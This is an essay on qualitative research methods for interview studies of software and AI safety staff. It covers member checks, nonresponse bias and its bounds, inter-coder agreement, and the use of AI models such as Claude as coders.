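Three recent studies of software developers and AI tools got different results from their member checks. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (September 2026), a study of a Danish company, the researchers asked 12 of their 21 interviewees whether each finding in the report matched their experience, whether any interpretation seemed inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything was missing. These are good questions because they invite criticism. The answers added explanation but did not change any interpretation.

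Some of the findings were hard to disagree with. The researchers found that developers manage, mitigate or absorb the psychological costs of AI, and "absorb" covers whatever the other two responses don't resolve, so anyone who had experienced a cost would fit at least one category.

Other findings were easier to dispute. Developers described the company's five-level scale of "AI maturity" as a source of pressure, and the researchers concluded that this pressure worsened the negative psychological effects. The twelve people who checked the report included two heads of business units and the director of the AI programme, who had also recruited the participants. If these three accepted the criticism, their agreement would be stronger evidence than an engineer's, since they had a reason to reject it. But all four comments that the paper quotes from these discussions come from engineers.

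For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), researchers interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company. Each pair had one frequent and one infrequent user of an AI coding tool, both from the same team. Nobody who commented on the draft disagreed with it, but the paper doesn't report how many people replied.

This agreement is slightly surprising because the published paper is unflattering to half of its participants. It describes infrequent users as more likely to give up quickly when the tool failed and to put little effort into learning it. One might expect at least one of the 27 participants to reply that the tool was bad at their kind of work. Perhaps the description was fair, or the draft was gentler than the final version. Participants who disliked the description may also have kept quiet because their employer was heavily promoting AI tools.

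The paper's main claim also compares two groups, so a reply such as "I think it accurately reflects my experiences" is useful evidence about one developer but not about the comparison.

By contrast, the four participants who discussed the preliminary findings of Stolze and Strässle (2026) contradicted some of those findings. Some of the material was specific enough to dispute. For example, one participant had estimated that reviewing code from an AI tool took three to four times as long as generating it, and someone from another company could easily reply that it takes his team half as long.

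One of the four became a co-author after Stolze had settled the codes and themes, and may have been unusually willing to argue about details or unusually sympathetic to the project. Either way, the contradictions show that the check could detect some errors, but not that Stolze and Strässle's original analysis was worse than the other two.

The Danish study and the study of paired developers may both be accurate, but agreement alone can't show that, because a weak check would produce the same replies as an accurate analysis. In *Qualitative research methods in health technology assessment*, Murphy, Dingwall and colleagues (1998) made this objection to a member check that Guba and Lincoln had presented as a success. Participants had not suggested a single correction to the interpretation. Guba and Lincoln took this as a sign of trust, but Murphy and colleagues thought it should raise doubts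 about whether the check could find errors at all.

### How much an endorsement is worth

When participants readily endorse false findings, their agreement is only weak evidence that a finding is true. Suppose, using invented rates, that 60 of 100 findings are true, and that a participant endorses 95% of the true findings and 70% of the false ones. The participant then endorses 57 true findings and 28 false ones. An endorsed finding therefore has a 67% chance of being true (57 of 85), which is barely higher than the 60% chance it had before the participant endorsed it.

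If participants endorsed only 20% of false findings, they would endorse eight of them instead of 28, and 57 of the 65 endorsed findings (88%) would be true.

| Probability that the finding is true | If people endorse 70% of false findings | If people endorse 20% of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 60% | 60% |
| After one endorsement | 67% | 88% |
| After one rejection | 20% | 9% |

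The last row is a reason to take objections seriously. Polite people rarely reject anything, so a rejection lowers the probability from 60% to 20%, while an endorsement raises it by only seven points. If eleven participants agree and one objects, the researcher should spend most of her time on the objection.

Many weak endorsements can together be strong evidence, but only if they are independent. With the polite rates, ten independent endorsements would raise the probability that a finding is true from 60% to 97%, because ten people would all endorse the same false finding only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

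Colleagues' judgments aren't independent. Suppose everyone in the circle already believes one in five of the false findings, so all ten people endorse those. For the other false findings, each person decides separately and agrees 62.5% of the time, which keeps each person's overall rate of agreement with false findings at 70%. All ten then endorse a false finding about 21% of the time, and ten endorsements raise the probability that a finding is true to only 81%.

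Ten evaluators at one company may all have heard that testing was cut short for a March launch. If the story began with one annoyed manager, interviewing all ten provides little more evidence than interviewing the manager. A researcher would learn more from a few people at different companies, provided they didn't get the story from the same essay or conference. She should also collect their answers before any group discussion, because people may go along with a respected colleague who has just agreed.

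### Making it easier to disagree

Researchers can do little about participants' politeness, but they can change the questions they ask. Very few studies seem to have tested whether the following remedies improve a member check, although survey researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them.

The easiest remedy is to make the statement specific enough to be wrong. Instead of "release dates determine how deep testing goes", the researcher could write, "In at least one of your last three evaluations, a release date shortened the tests by a day or more." An evaluator can compare this with what happened and say no without criticising anyone's analysis. Forer's experiment shows the danger of vague statements, but he didn't test whether specific ones avoid it. Each specific statement also covers only part of the theme, so the researcher may need several.

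Asking people to choose between rival interpretations removes the option of simply agreeing. When Schuman and Presser asked a third group to choose who was more to blame for crime, about 46% chose individuals and 54% social conditions. In the agree-or-disagree versions, the majority had switched sides depending on the wording. In a member check, an evaluator could choose between "We stopped because the launch date moved" and "We had already found the dangerous ability, and the date made no difference". She also needs the options "both" and "neither", since the researcher may have missed the real reason.

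Researchers can also ask directly for counterexamples. *Defining Optimal Post-prison Care for Those With Psychosis* invited experts to a "stress test" of a proposed model of care and asked them to think of reasons why it would fail. Fourteen people produced 47 cards with ideas and 17 further comments. This shows that experts can find plenty to criticise when asked to, but the study had no comparison group that received an ordinary request for feedback. People who are asked for faults will probably find some even in a good model, so researchers still have to judge whether each objection is right.

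In a less common check, participants don't see the finding. Murphy and colleagues describe researchers who predict how members of a group will react to hypothetical cases and then compare the predictions with the answers. The researcher might predict that an evaluator with half her tests finished and a launch brought forward by ten days would drop the slowest tests first. She would write this down, describe the case to several evaluators and ask what they would do. The evaluators can't politely agree with the prediction because they haven't seen it. But a failed prediction may only mean that the case left out something important, and even a successful one shows only how people say they would act.

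Anonymous replies should help most when disagreement is embarrassing. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reviewed survey experiments and found that people admit to more sensitive behaviour on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. That supports anonymity for a question such as "Has a manager asked you to soften a result?" It is less clear that anonymity makes people more willing to criticise a stranger's analysis. Anonymity also prevents the researcher from asking what a short comment meant, and in a small field the comment may still identify its author.

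A neutral person could collect the replies instead. The Bangalore results suggest that participants should find it easier to criticise findings when the person asking didn't produce them, though Dell and colleagues studied technology, not member checks. Researchers on the conservation project took steps in this direction. They held the sessions in local homes instead of ranger stations, kept law enforcement and charity representatives out, and met men and women separately, each group with a facilitator of the same gender. They did not test whether these steps increased disagreement.

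For AI safety staff, the neutral person should come from outside the participant's company and preferably not be a likely future employer. She must also know enough to understand objections such as one about how a test was scored. Participants should agree beforehand to let her read their replies, since they may have trusted only the original interviewer.

Researchers could measure polite agreement directly by mixing the real findings with foils, which are plausible statements that the data don't support. George Bishop and colleagues used a similar method for *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). They asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion on it. No well-known member check seems to have used foils, so nobody knows how well they would work with AI safety staff.

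Suppose twelve evaluators read six findings and two foils. One foil states that most evaluators prefer to write their reports before testing is complete, which nobody said in the interviews. If eleven of the twelve endorse a real finding but eight endorse this foil, the agreement with the real finding means little. If nobody endorses the foil, the check looks much stronger. But twelve people is a small sample, so even then the true rate of endorsing such statements could be as high as 24% (the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval).

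A good foil is difficult to write. It has to be plausible, because everyone will reject an absurd statement, including people who would politely accept a plausible mistake. But a plausible statement may turn out to be true, even if nobody said it in 20 interviews. The researcher should therefore ask for an example whenever someone endorses a foil.

Foils also involve some deception, which can damage trust in a field where people talk to each other. The researcher could reduce the deception by saying in the instructions that some statements have no support in the interviews, without identifying them. This would also give participants permission to disagree. She should identify the foils as soon as each person has answered, and shouldn't use damaging ones such as "Managers hide failed safety tests", which could become a rumour before she explains.

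### When staff reject an accurate finding

Encouraging disagreement creates the opposite risk, that participants will reject a correct finding because it embarrasses them or their employer. This risk was present at Emerson and Pollner's session, where some people read the papers as a political threat. Staff at an AI company that has promised thorough testing might likewise reject the finding that "release dates determine how deep testing goes".

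When participants dispute a finding, it is hard to tell whether they are correcting an error or protecting themselves. Another of the member checks that Madill and Sullivan analysed concerned a married couple's conversations at home. The researcher suggested that the kitchen was the wife's domain and that her husband was a helper there. The husband said, "I don't think it's as clear-cut as that", and pointed out that he did most of the clearing up and washing up. His wife mostly agreed with the researcher. He may have been defending his image, or the researcher may have overlooked the work he did. Counting who washed up for a month would settle how much of it he did, but not whether "helper" was a fair word for him.

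People may also reject a finding because they can't see the pattern it describes. Gobo notes that some of Emerson and Pollner's audience didn't recognise themselves because they were unaware of their motives or the consequences of their actions. An evaluator who has always worked to tight deadlines may sincerely believe that the deadlines don't affect her tests. But researchers should be careful with this explanation, because it can be used to dismiss any objection, as in Tom's case.

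The arithmetic changes when a finding is embarrassing. Suppose again that the finding has a 60% chance of being true, but that staff endorse embarrassing findings only 50% of the time when they are true and 20% when they are false. A rejection lowers the probability only to 48%, compared with 20% for the polite participants above. An endorsement raises it to 79%, compared with 67%. Researchers therefore learn more from an admission against a person's own interest than from an expected denial, which is weak evidence.

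When someone objects to a finding, the researcher can learn more by asking whether it is false, unfair or merely unwise to publish. A manager might answer that the launch did shorten the tests, but that the paper should mention the extra tests his team ran afterwards. He has confirmed the finding and added a relevant fact. If he says only that the finding "doesn't reflect our culture", the researcher can ask which evaluation it describes incorrectly. She can also ask someone with less to lose, such as an evaluator who has left the company, although former employees may have grievances.

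Researchers who fear that participants will reject a finding may soften it before showing it to them. The early themes in *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, glossed over participants' trauma because the researcher had tried so hard to emphasise their strengths. A participant told her that "it's okay to call it how it is". Not everyone will be so frank. If the AI company's staff had received a milder statement, such as "release dates are one of several factors in planning", they would probably all have agreed with it.

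## Low response to invitations and to member checks

People who reply may agree only out of politeness, but many people don't reply at all. For *How young people perceive change to occur in family therapy*, a study of treatment for anorexia, researchers approached 46 young people and interviewed 15. Twelve declined, 14 showed some interest but then became unreachable or unavailable, and the researchers could not reach the other five. They later sent the 15 participants a summary of the findings. After up to three attempts, they received three replies, all saying the results fitted well.

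The 31 young people who gave no interview may have had quite different experiences of treatment from those who did, but the study has no data to show this either way. The 12 participants who did not respond to the summary had already been interviewed, so the study has their accounts but not their opinion of the analysis. In a study of AI safety staff, refusals weaken any claim about practitioners in general. When participants don't respond to the member check, there is less evidence that the researcher understood the people she interviewed.

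### How missing people distort an average

A low response rate doesn't make a result wrong by itself. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, express nonresponse bias, the error that missing people cause in an average, as a product:

bias = (share of people missing) × (responders' average − nonresponders' average)

The share missing is the number of people who didn't answer divided by the number asked. Field and colleagues invited 182 people to interviews on automated AI research and interviewed 25, so the share missing is 157 out of 182, or 86%. The difference in brackets depends on the question, so the same study can have a large bias on one question and none on another. The formula also works for percentages, because a percentage is an average in which each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

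Researchers usually know what share of the people they invited did not respond, but not how those people's answers would have differed from the ones they received. If the answers would have been the same on average, nonresponse causes no bias, however many people did not respond. A low response rate therefore makes a large bias possible but does not prove that there is one.

Groves and Couper illustrate this with a survey of spending on clothes in which responders spent $201 on average:

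| Response rate | Nonresponders' average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 95% | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 60% | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 60% | $501 | −$120.00 |

A survey with a 60% response rate whose nonresponders resemble its responders is more accurate than one with a 95% response rate whose nonresponders are very different from its responders.

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, collected 959 estimates of nonresponse bias from 59 studies designed to measure it. They found little or no relationship between a survey's response rate and the size of the bias, which varied greatly between questions in the same survey.

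Michael Brick and Roger Tourangeau reanalysed these data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* (2017) and found that response rates were somewhat more strongly related to bias across whole surveys than across single estimates. According to their slides, *Responsive Designs to Reduce Nonresponse Bias* (2018), the correlation was −0.19 across single estimates and between −0.26 and −0.41 across surveys, depending on how they weighted the surveys. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in bias. A blog post on the reanalysis, *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), notes that the results were also somewhat sensitive to how Brick and Tourangeau combined each survey's estimates into one score.

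Large biases tend to appear when a question is related to the decision to take part. Voting is one example from the slides, because people with a sense of civic duty both vote and answer surveys. Records showed that 43.7% of the 2,689 people in a sample had voted, compared with 57.0% of the 904 who responded, so about 37% of the nonresponders had voted. The bias is the nonresponse rate times the difference between responders and nonresponders: 66% × (57 − 37), or about 13 percentage points.

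Low response rates could also bias what interviews with AI researchers find about openness. Almost all the participants in the study by Field and colleagues favoured transparency measures. People who agree to discuss their work with an outside researcher may well like transparency more than those who refuse, although nobody has measured this. A low response rate is less worrying for questions such as whether computing power or data limits progress, because the answer has no obvious connection with willingness to be interviewed.

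Comparing two groups doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose that, among both company staff and academics, people who refuse an interview are 20 percentage points less likely than participants to expect rapid automation of research. If 90% of company staff and 60% of academics refuse, the study overstates the share who expect it by 18 points among company staff and 12 among academics, exaggerating the gap between them by six points. Field and colleagues do not report how many people they invited from each group, so readers can't check whether this affected the divide they found.

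### How wrong could the result be?

A researcher can calculate the lowest and highest possible results without knowing anything about the people who didn't reply. Suppose she interviews 25 people and sends all of them her findings. Ten reply, and nine of them agree, so she reports 90% agreement. Agreement among all 25 could be anywhere from 36% (9 out of 25), if the other 15 would all have disagreed, to 96% (24 out of 25), if they would all have agreed.

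Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general rule for bounding the share of yeses on a yes-or-no question. The lower bound is the share of yeses among responders multiplied by the response rate, and the upper bound adds the share who didn't respond. The gap between the bounds therefore always equals the nonresponse rate, here 60 points. Inviting more people doesn't narrow the gap unless a larger share reply.

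A recent study of how software teams review documentation, *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), had almost the same numbers. The researchers sent their findings to all 31 participants, and 13 replied. Twelve confirmed the analysis. The other agreed only in part, believing that good documentation depends mainly on how well the writer understands the software, and that review merely verifies it. Because 18 participants did not reply, full agreement among the 31 could be anywhere from 39% to 97%.

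Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. If none of the 157 researchers who were not interviewed shared this view, 20 of the 182 (11%) would hold it. If all of them did, 177 (97%) would. The upper bound assumes that the other five participants did not hold the view, and neither bound applies to AI researchers whom the study never invited.

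These bounds don't depend on guesses about people who didn't respond, but they are seldom the best estimate because the extremes require all the missing people to think alike. Dominitz and Manski discuss an American election poll from summer 2024 in which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses. Among respondents who chose between the two candidates, 54% preferred Donald Trump. The bounds for all those voters run from about 1% to 99%, and neither extreme was plausible. The poll's published margin of error, 2.8 points, was too small because it didn't account for nonresponse.

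If a researcher must give a single figure and knows nothing about the missing people, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, which minimizes the largest possible error. The midpoint is 66% for the member check and 54% for the invited AI researchers. Using the midpoint amounts to assuming that the missing people are evenly split, which is probably too pessimistic for a member check, where most people who reply agree.

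Assumptions can narrow the range, provided the researcher states them. Manski, in *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse*, explores the middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming that nonresponse is random within groups. The results for the 182 invited researchers depend heavily on the assumption:

| Assumption about the 157 who did not take part | Share of all 182 who hold the view |
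|---|---|
| None | 11% to 97% |
| They are no more worried than participants | 11% to 80% |
| Between 40% and 80% of them hold the view | 45% to 80% |
| They hold the view as often as participants | 80% |

The second assumption is plausible because the invitation was about AI automating AI research, a subject likely to attract people who take it seriously. It could still be wrong if the most worried researchers work at companies that discourage interviews. The 40% in the third row is only an illustration, and anyone using such a figure would need evidence for it.

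More replies narrow the range without any assumption about those who stay silent. If the researcher with 15 silent participants reaches five of them by phone and four agree, the range narrows from 36–96% to 52–92%.

### Why AI safety staff may not answer

No study seems to have asked AI safety practitioners why they refuse interviews or ignore member checks. Field and colleagues do not say why 157 people did not take part. The reasons below are documented to varying degrees in other groups, so applying them to AI safety practitioners is an inference.

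Lack of time is a well-documented reason for not taking part, but lack of interest can matter more. *Patients’ Perspective on Mental Health Specialist Video Consultations in Primary Care* reports that 18 patients declined an interview after hearing the details, nine because they weren't interested and six because they had no time. An AI safety evaluator may be too busy in the weeks before a launch, and one who has time may not be interested in what a sociologist concludes about evaluators.

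The nearest evidence about technical professionals comes from *Knowledge and Recommendations of Stakeholders Regarding Ethical Oversight*, an interview study on data science in health research. Of the 22 invited experts who did not take part, 13 never replied, six declined, and three had problems such as scheduling or bureaucratic delays. Five of the 13 who never replied and five of the six who declined were data science researchers. They may have been more reluctant than policymakers or ethics committee members, or the study may just have invited more of them.

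Employers can prevent researchers from inviting staff to take part in a study. An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, invited 18 care homes in Chengdu, China, and only five agreed to take part. Staff at the other 13 had no chance to decide, and in the five that agreed, administrators helped to choose the candidates. An AI company that requires approval for outside interviews could similarly keep a whole group of evaluators out of a study. Many companies probably have such rules, but it is unknown how often they stop safety staff from answering researchers.

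Confidentiality may also keep people silent after the interview. An evaluator who was comfortable talking may hesitate to comment in writing on a finding about safety tests, in case her comment reveals something about an unreleased model. This is also an inference, but there is better evidence that anonymity can make a check difficult. *Is It Safe To Learn And Share?* (2025), a study of professional communities in software development, collected its first answers anonymously and so could not invite the same people to check the findings. It had to advertise a public survey instead, for which no response rate could be calculated.

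Studies also lose participants over time. *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors* lost eight of 33 participants before the final check, three to illness, three to death and two because contact was lost. AI researchers are younger, but they change jobs, and a summary sent to an old work address won't reach them. Four of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed had already left a leading AI company.

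Findings can become outdated while the researcher is analysing them. *The work, goals, challenges, achievements, and recommendations of orphan medicinal product organizations* studied groups working on drugs for rare diseases in India. The government announced policy changes during the months the study took to complete, and some interviewees' clarifications addressed the new rules rather than what they had originally described. An AI safety researcher who gets a summary of her views on last year's models might decide that correcting it isn't worth the trouble and not reply.

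Frequent requests are the least documented reason for low response. Several research groups study AI safety staff, so well-known practitioners probably receive many invitations and may turn down most of them. Researchers could check this by asking each person how many similar requests they had received in the past year.

### What might raise the response rate

The easiest step is to ask about the member check at the end of the interview. For *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, the researcher asked 15 interviewees whether they wanted their transcript, and only two did. Those two had a month to make changes and got a reminder two weeks before the deadline. The researcher knew that the other 13 had chosen not to check anything, so there was no need to follow up with them. For AI safety staff, a private email address also helps because it will still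 work after a change of job.

Researchers should send participants something to check soon after the interview. Under the protocol for *Exploring right ventricular function applicability in a prediction model*, a study involving parents of premature babies, parents are to receive their transcripts within one to two weeks. The researchers decided against returning the analysis, partly because it would not be ready for months and they might lose contact with more parents by then. As a compromise, an AI safety study could send each participant a few lines within two weeks on how the researcher understood them, and send the overall findings later.

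Short summaries are easier to read, but it is unclear whether they get more people to respond. For *Clinician perspectives on the process of change*, ten of 12 clinicians replied to a short summary, although two of the 12 were also leading the study. For *Regression Testing in Remote and Hybrid Software Teams* (2026), 17 of 20 participants completed a questionnaire that summarised the findings and asked how far they agreed. For *A Second Set of Eyes*, only 13 of 31 people responded when sent a two-page summary with the full draft. The response was higher in the Danish study of the psychological costs of AI, where 12 of 21 interviewees accepted a 15-page report and an interview. These studies differ in much more than document length, so they can't establish that one page works better than 15.

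A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that extra demands put busy professionals off. For *Effectiveness of strategies to encourage general practitioners to accept an offer*, researchers wrote to 14,000 Australian doctors offering free access to an online information service. When the offer came with no research tasks, 27% accepted. In the six groups that were asked to do research tasks, between 8% and 12% accepted, and the rate was lowest among doctors who were also offered professional development points. Accepting a free service isn't the same as checking findings, but the trial suggests that a member check with two questions would get more replies than one with ten.

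Calls let the researcher follow up a vague answer, but they may reduce the number of replies. Oates, Crichton and colleagues (2022), in *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, randomly assigned the method for 154 online interviews on sensitive topics. Audio and video interviews had substantially lower completion rates and higher costs, with little evidence of any difference in the data. In an experiment with 634 iPhone users, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, found that people gave more precise answers and disclosed more sensitive information by text message than by voice. In *Don't Disturb Me*, participants could choose how to respond, and eight of the ten who gave feedback wrote an email, while two arranged a call of about 20 minutes. Written replies therefore seem the best default, with a short call as an option.

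Personal contact had the largest effect on response in these studies. An and colleagues first tried to phone all 31 of their participants, then sent summaries through the messaging app WeChat to those they reached. Fourteen completed the check that way. The researcher discussed the summary face to face with the other 17, so all 31 had taken part within ten days. Nobody asked for a substantive correction. The response rate is impressive, but some participants who would not have replied without the follow-up may have agreed out of politeness.

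Payment has the same drawback, and there is little evidence about its effect on member checks. For *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), researchers paid interviewees an extra £5 to comment on the findings. Ten did, and none had a major objection, but the study had no unpaid comparison group. Five pounds is unlikely to persuade a well-paid researcher at an AI company, and some employers may not allow staff to accept it.

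Reminders help most when they bring in underrepresented people. If eight outside evaluators and no company staff have replied, a reminder that brings in three more outside evaluators raises the response rate but may leave the bias unchanged. For this reason, Brick and Tourangeau recommend putting more effort into reaching some people than others. The researcher could send one general reminder and then contact the company staff individually.

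A researcher can also compare early replies with late ones. If 90% of the people who answered at once agreed but only 60% of those who needed two reminders did, the people who never answered may agree even less often. Finding no difference is mildly reassuring. The comparison assumes that nonresponders resemble late responders, which may be false for someone whose employer has forbidden a reply. It also requires everyone to answer in the same format. An and colleagues' early and late participants can't be compared fairly because one group answered in writing and the other spoke to the interviewer.

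Finally, the researcher can ask nonresponders why they didn't respond instead of asking for their opinion. *Web-based survey among animal researchers on publication practices and incentives* did this with a brief email listing possible reasons, including lack of time and uncertainty about the legal consequences. A version for AI safety staff could add "my employer doesn't allow it" and "the findings are out of date". This can be useful even if few people answer. Groves and Couper calculate that detecting the $120 bias in their clothing example would take only seven nonresponders, whereas detecting the $1.35 bias would take more than 20,000.

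### Reporting silence

Some researchers treat silence as acceptance when they ask interviewees to check their transcripts. For *Unravelling functional neurology*, the researchers sent transcripts to the chiropractors they had interviewed and told them that a lack of feedback would be interpreted as acceptance. The warning makes this fairer, but someone who never opened the email would still be counted as accepting. The study on speaking up in a health system did not make the mistake of treating silence as acceptance.

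Counting silence as agreement can be very misleading. In the example with 25 participants, counting the 15 who didn't reply as agreeing gives 96% agreement, the highest figure the replies allow. The figure would also be 96% if only one person had replied and that person had objected. If nobody had replied because the email went to spam, it would be 100%. Silence should never be reported as agreement, because this tends to produce a higher figure when the researcher reaches fewer people.

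A paper should instead state how many people the researcher contacted, how many replied and what they said. *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness*, a study of public health staff in Ireland, does this in two sentences: five of eight participants confirmed the interpretation of their quotations, and three did not respond. A table can also show who is missing. For the 25 participants in the example, it might look like this:

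| Employer | Interviewed | Replied | Agreed | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 10 | 2 | 2 | 20–100% |
| Outside evaluator | 8 | 5 | 4 | 50–88% |
| Government | 7 | 3 | 3 | 43–100% |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 9 | 36–96% |

Readers can see that eight of the ten company employees did not reply, so the check provides very little evidence about how company staff view the findings. They can also see that the one person who disagreed works for an outside evaluator. If colleagues could guess who that person is, the researcher should merge the rows for replies and report the objection without mentioning the employer.

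## Second coders, AI coders and records of the analysis

A researcher can have her analysis checked without taking more of her participants' time, even if they never reply. Someone else can code the same transcripts, look for interviews that contradict the findings, or read her notes on how she reached them. Most of the evidence on these checks comes from health research, education and studies of how people use computers, so it applies to interviews with AI safety staff only by analogy.

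### Measuring agreement between two coders

Suppose the researcher who interviewed the 20 evaluators wants to check her code "test cut short before release". She picks 50 passages and gives them to a second coder, along with the codebook but not her own codes. Each of them decides independently whether the code applies:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 7 |
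| First coder: no | 5 | 18 |

They agree on 38 of the 50 passages, or 76%. But two people who had read nothing would also agree on some passages by luck. The first coder said yes to 54% of the passages and the second to 50%. If they had handed out those yeses at random, both would have said yes to 27% of the passages (0.54 × 0.50) and no to 23% (0.46 × 0.50), which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

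kappa = (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

The score of 0.52 means that the coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's widely cited scale but "fair" on the one in UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025). *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) reports that Landis and Koch described their own scale as "clearly arbitrary". The correction for chance is also debatable. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes it as an "always guess" model, but real coders probably guess only on difficult passages, if at all.

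The coders then read the 12 disputed passages together. Perhaps the second coder included tests that finished on time but with fewer runs, which belong under another code. The coders rewrite the rule and try it on new passages, because a second score on the same 50 would partly measure how well they remember the discussion.

The researcher should also report her finding under each coder's decisions. The two coders said yes 27 and 25 times but disagreed on 12 passages, so similar totals don't prove that they coded alike. The published finding also counts evaluators, not passages. If the first coder's decisions give 9 of 20 evaluators and the second's give 7, readers can see how much the finding depends on the coder.

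Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which also gives 0.52 here. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with more than two coders and when some coders skipped passages. It can also treat a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than a complete mismatch. Krippendorff's customary minimum is 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. By that standard, the rule for "test cut short before release" needs more work.

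Coders who settle everything in a meeting can reach full agreement through deference or bargaining. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, describes a study in which a medical illustrator often deferred to a more senior researcher while they coded interviews with cancer patients. In another of his studies, coders gave way on one passage to win support on another. One researcher's experiences can't show how common these problems are, but a PhD student who codes interviews with her supervisor could easily defer in the same way. Halpin recommends comparing codes anonymously before any discussion and asking one member of the team to argue against the dominant theme.

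### The objection from reflexive thematic analysis

McDonald and colleagues found agreement scores in only about one in nine qualitative papers at two major conferences on computing and people between 2016 and 2018. Some researchers reject these scores on principle. In reflexive thematic analysis, an approach developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the researcher's perspective is part of the analysis. *Validation, visibility, vagueness and variation* quotes a description of coding as an "inherently subjective process". On this view, a former evaluator and a sociologist should notice different things in a transcript, and training them until they agree may only teach each to ignore what the other missed.

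A second reader can still be useful. In *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients and health professionals in Jordan, a second researcher read six early transcripts and discussed them with the lead analyst. They used their different readings to reconsider their assumptions and the boundaries between codes. They did not seek consensus, and the lead analyst made the final decisions.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, applied this approach to the instructions that people and AI systems receive for red teaming. Three authors reviewed overlapping parts of a collection of 228 exercises and methods. They combined their codes into thirteen ways that instructions differ, such as in length and in whether they define harm. They treated disagreement between coders as "material for discussion rather than measurement error".

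This makes sense for choosing the thirteen dimensions, but less so for counts. A researcher who publishes "9 of 20 evaluators" implies that someone else applying her rule to the same transcripts would also find about nine. If she thinks a competent colleague might just as easily find four, she should leave the number out. McDonald and colleagues similarly consider agreement scores useful when researchers report quantitative results, but unsuitable when developing the codes is part of the analysis.

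One study can use both kinds of coding. Feffer and colleagues found that definitions of harm overlapped with worked examples and evaluation criteria, so two of the researchers coded the instructions again according to whether they contained explicit definitions, brief glosses or neither. They needed a clear distinction because they later tested whether definitions affect how often attacks succeed. They could have calculated agreement for this category alone and still treated the rest of the coding as interpretation.

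When coders split the transcripts between them, differences in how they apply the codebook may look like differences between participants. In *We'll have to see how it works*, an interview study of researchers working on AI in health care, two people independently coded the same four transcripts, agreed on a codebook and then divided the other nine between them. They followed Braun and Clarke in not calculating agreement. Having both code one or two of those nine would have helped check whether they were applying the codebook consistently.

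### AI models as coders

Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions. They gave it the anonymised transcripts one at a time in separate sessions, so one interview couldn't affect how it classified the next, and they allowed it to answer "unsure". For the question of whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, they also asked it for supporting quotations and whether the participant had stated the position or only implied it. These precautions are sensible because the "unsure" option makes it less likely that a vague answer ends up in a definite category, and a person can check the quotations quickly.

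The prompt also included the type of organisation each participant worked for. This is a weakness because one of the study's main findings is that company researchers and academics see the subject differently. If Claude associated company researchers with certain views, it may have classified their ambiguous remarks to match and so exaggerated the difference. The label may have had no effect, and repeating the classification without it would help to show whether it did. Field and colleagues calculated no agreement between coders and don't report comparing Claude's classifications with a person's. With only 25 transcripts, a second person could have classified them all.

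Using an AI coder raises a further problem in studies of AI companies, because the model may belong to a participant's employer or to a competitor. Field and colleagues interviewed people from Anthropic and from rivals such as OpenAI. Participants may be willing to let a researcher read their transcript but not to have it sent to another company's model, so the consent form should name the model and explain how its provider handles the data.

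Recent tests suggest that good models can code about as well as trained people on some tasks. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five AI models and three people apply 72 codes to messages from teachers using an AI platform. The people's codes overlapped more with one another's (0.52, where 1 means identical sets of codes) than with the models' (0.30), so the models did worse by the usual standard of agreement. An education researcher then compared sets of codes without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a clear preference, the researcher chose the person's codes 51.5% of the time.

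The results behind this average varied widely between models and between codes. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of comparisons, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. One code, "tiered scaffolding", required coders to infer that a teacher wanted to support pupils at different levels. When a human coder and a model disagreed about this code, the expert endorsed 86% of the human coders' uses and 27% of the models'. For "inquiry and deep questions", the figures were 23% and 65%, because the human coders had often overlooked it. These percentages are based on few comparisons per code and one expert's judgement, and another expert might have sided with the human coders more often.

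In interviews with AI safety staff, a model may similarly do well with the code "mentions a release date" and badly with "hints that a manager discouraged the test". Researchers should therefore check an AI coder separately for each code that supports a published finding. Human coders can also agree with each other and still misapply a code. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the three people agreed fairly well on when to apply a code for planning entire lessons, but the expert thought they had applied it too rarely.

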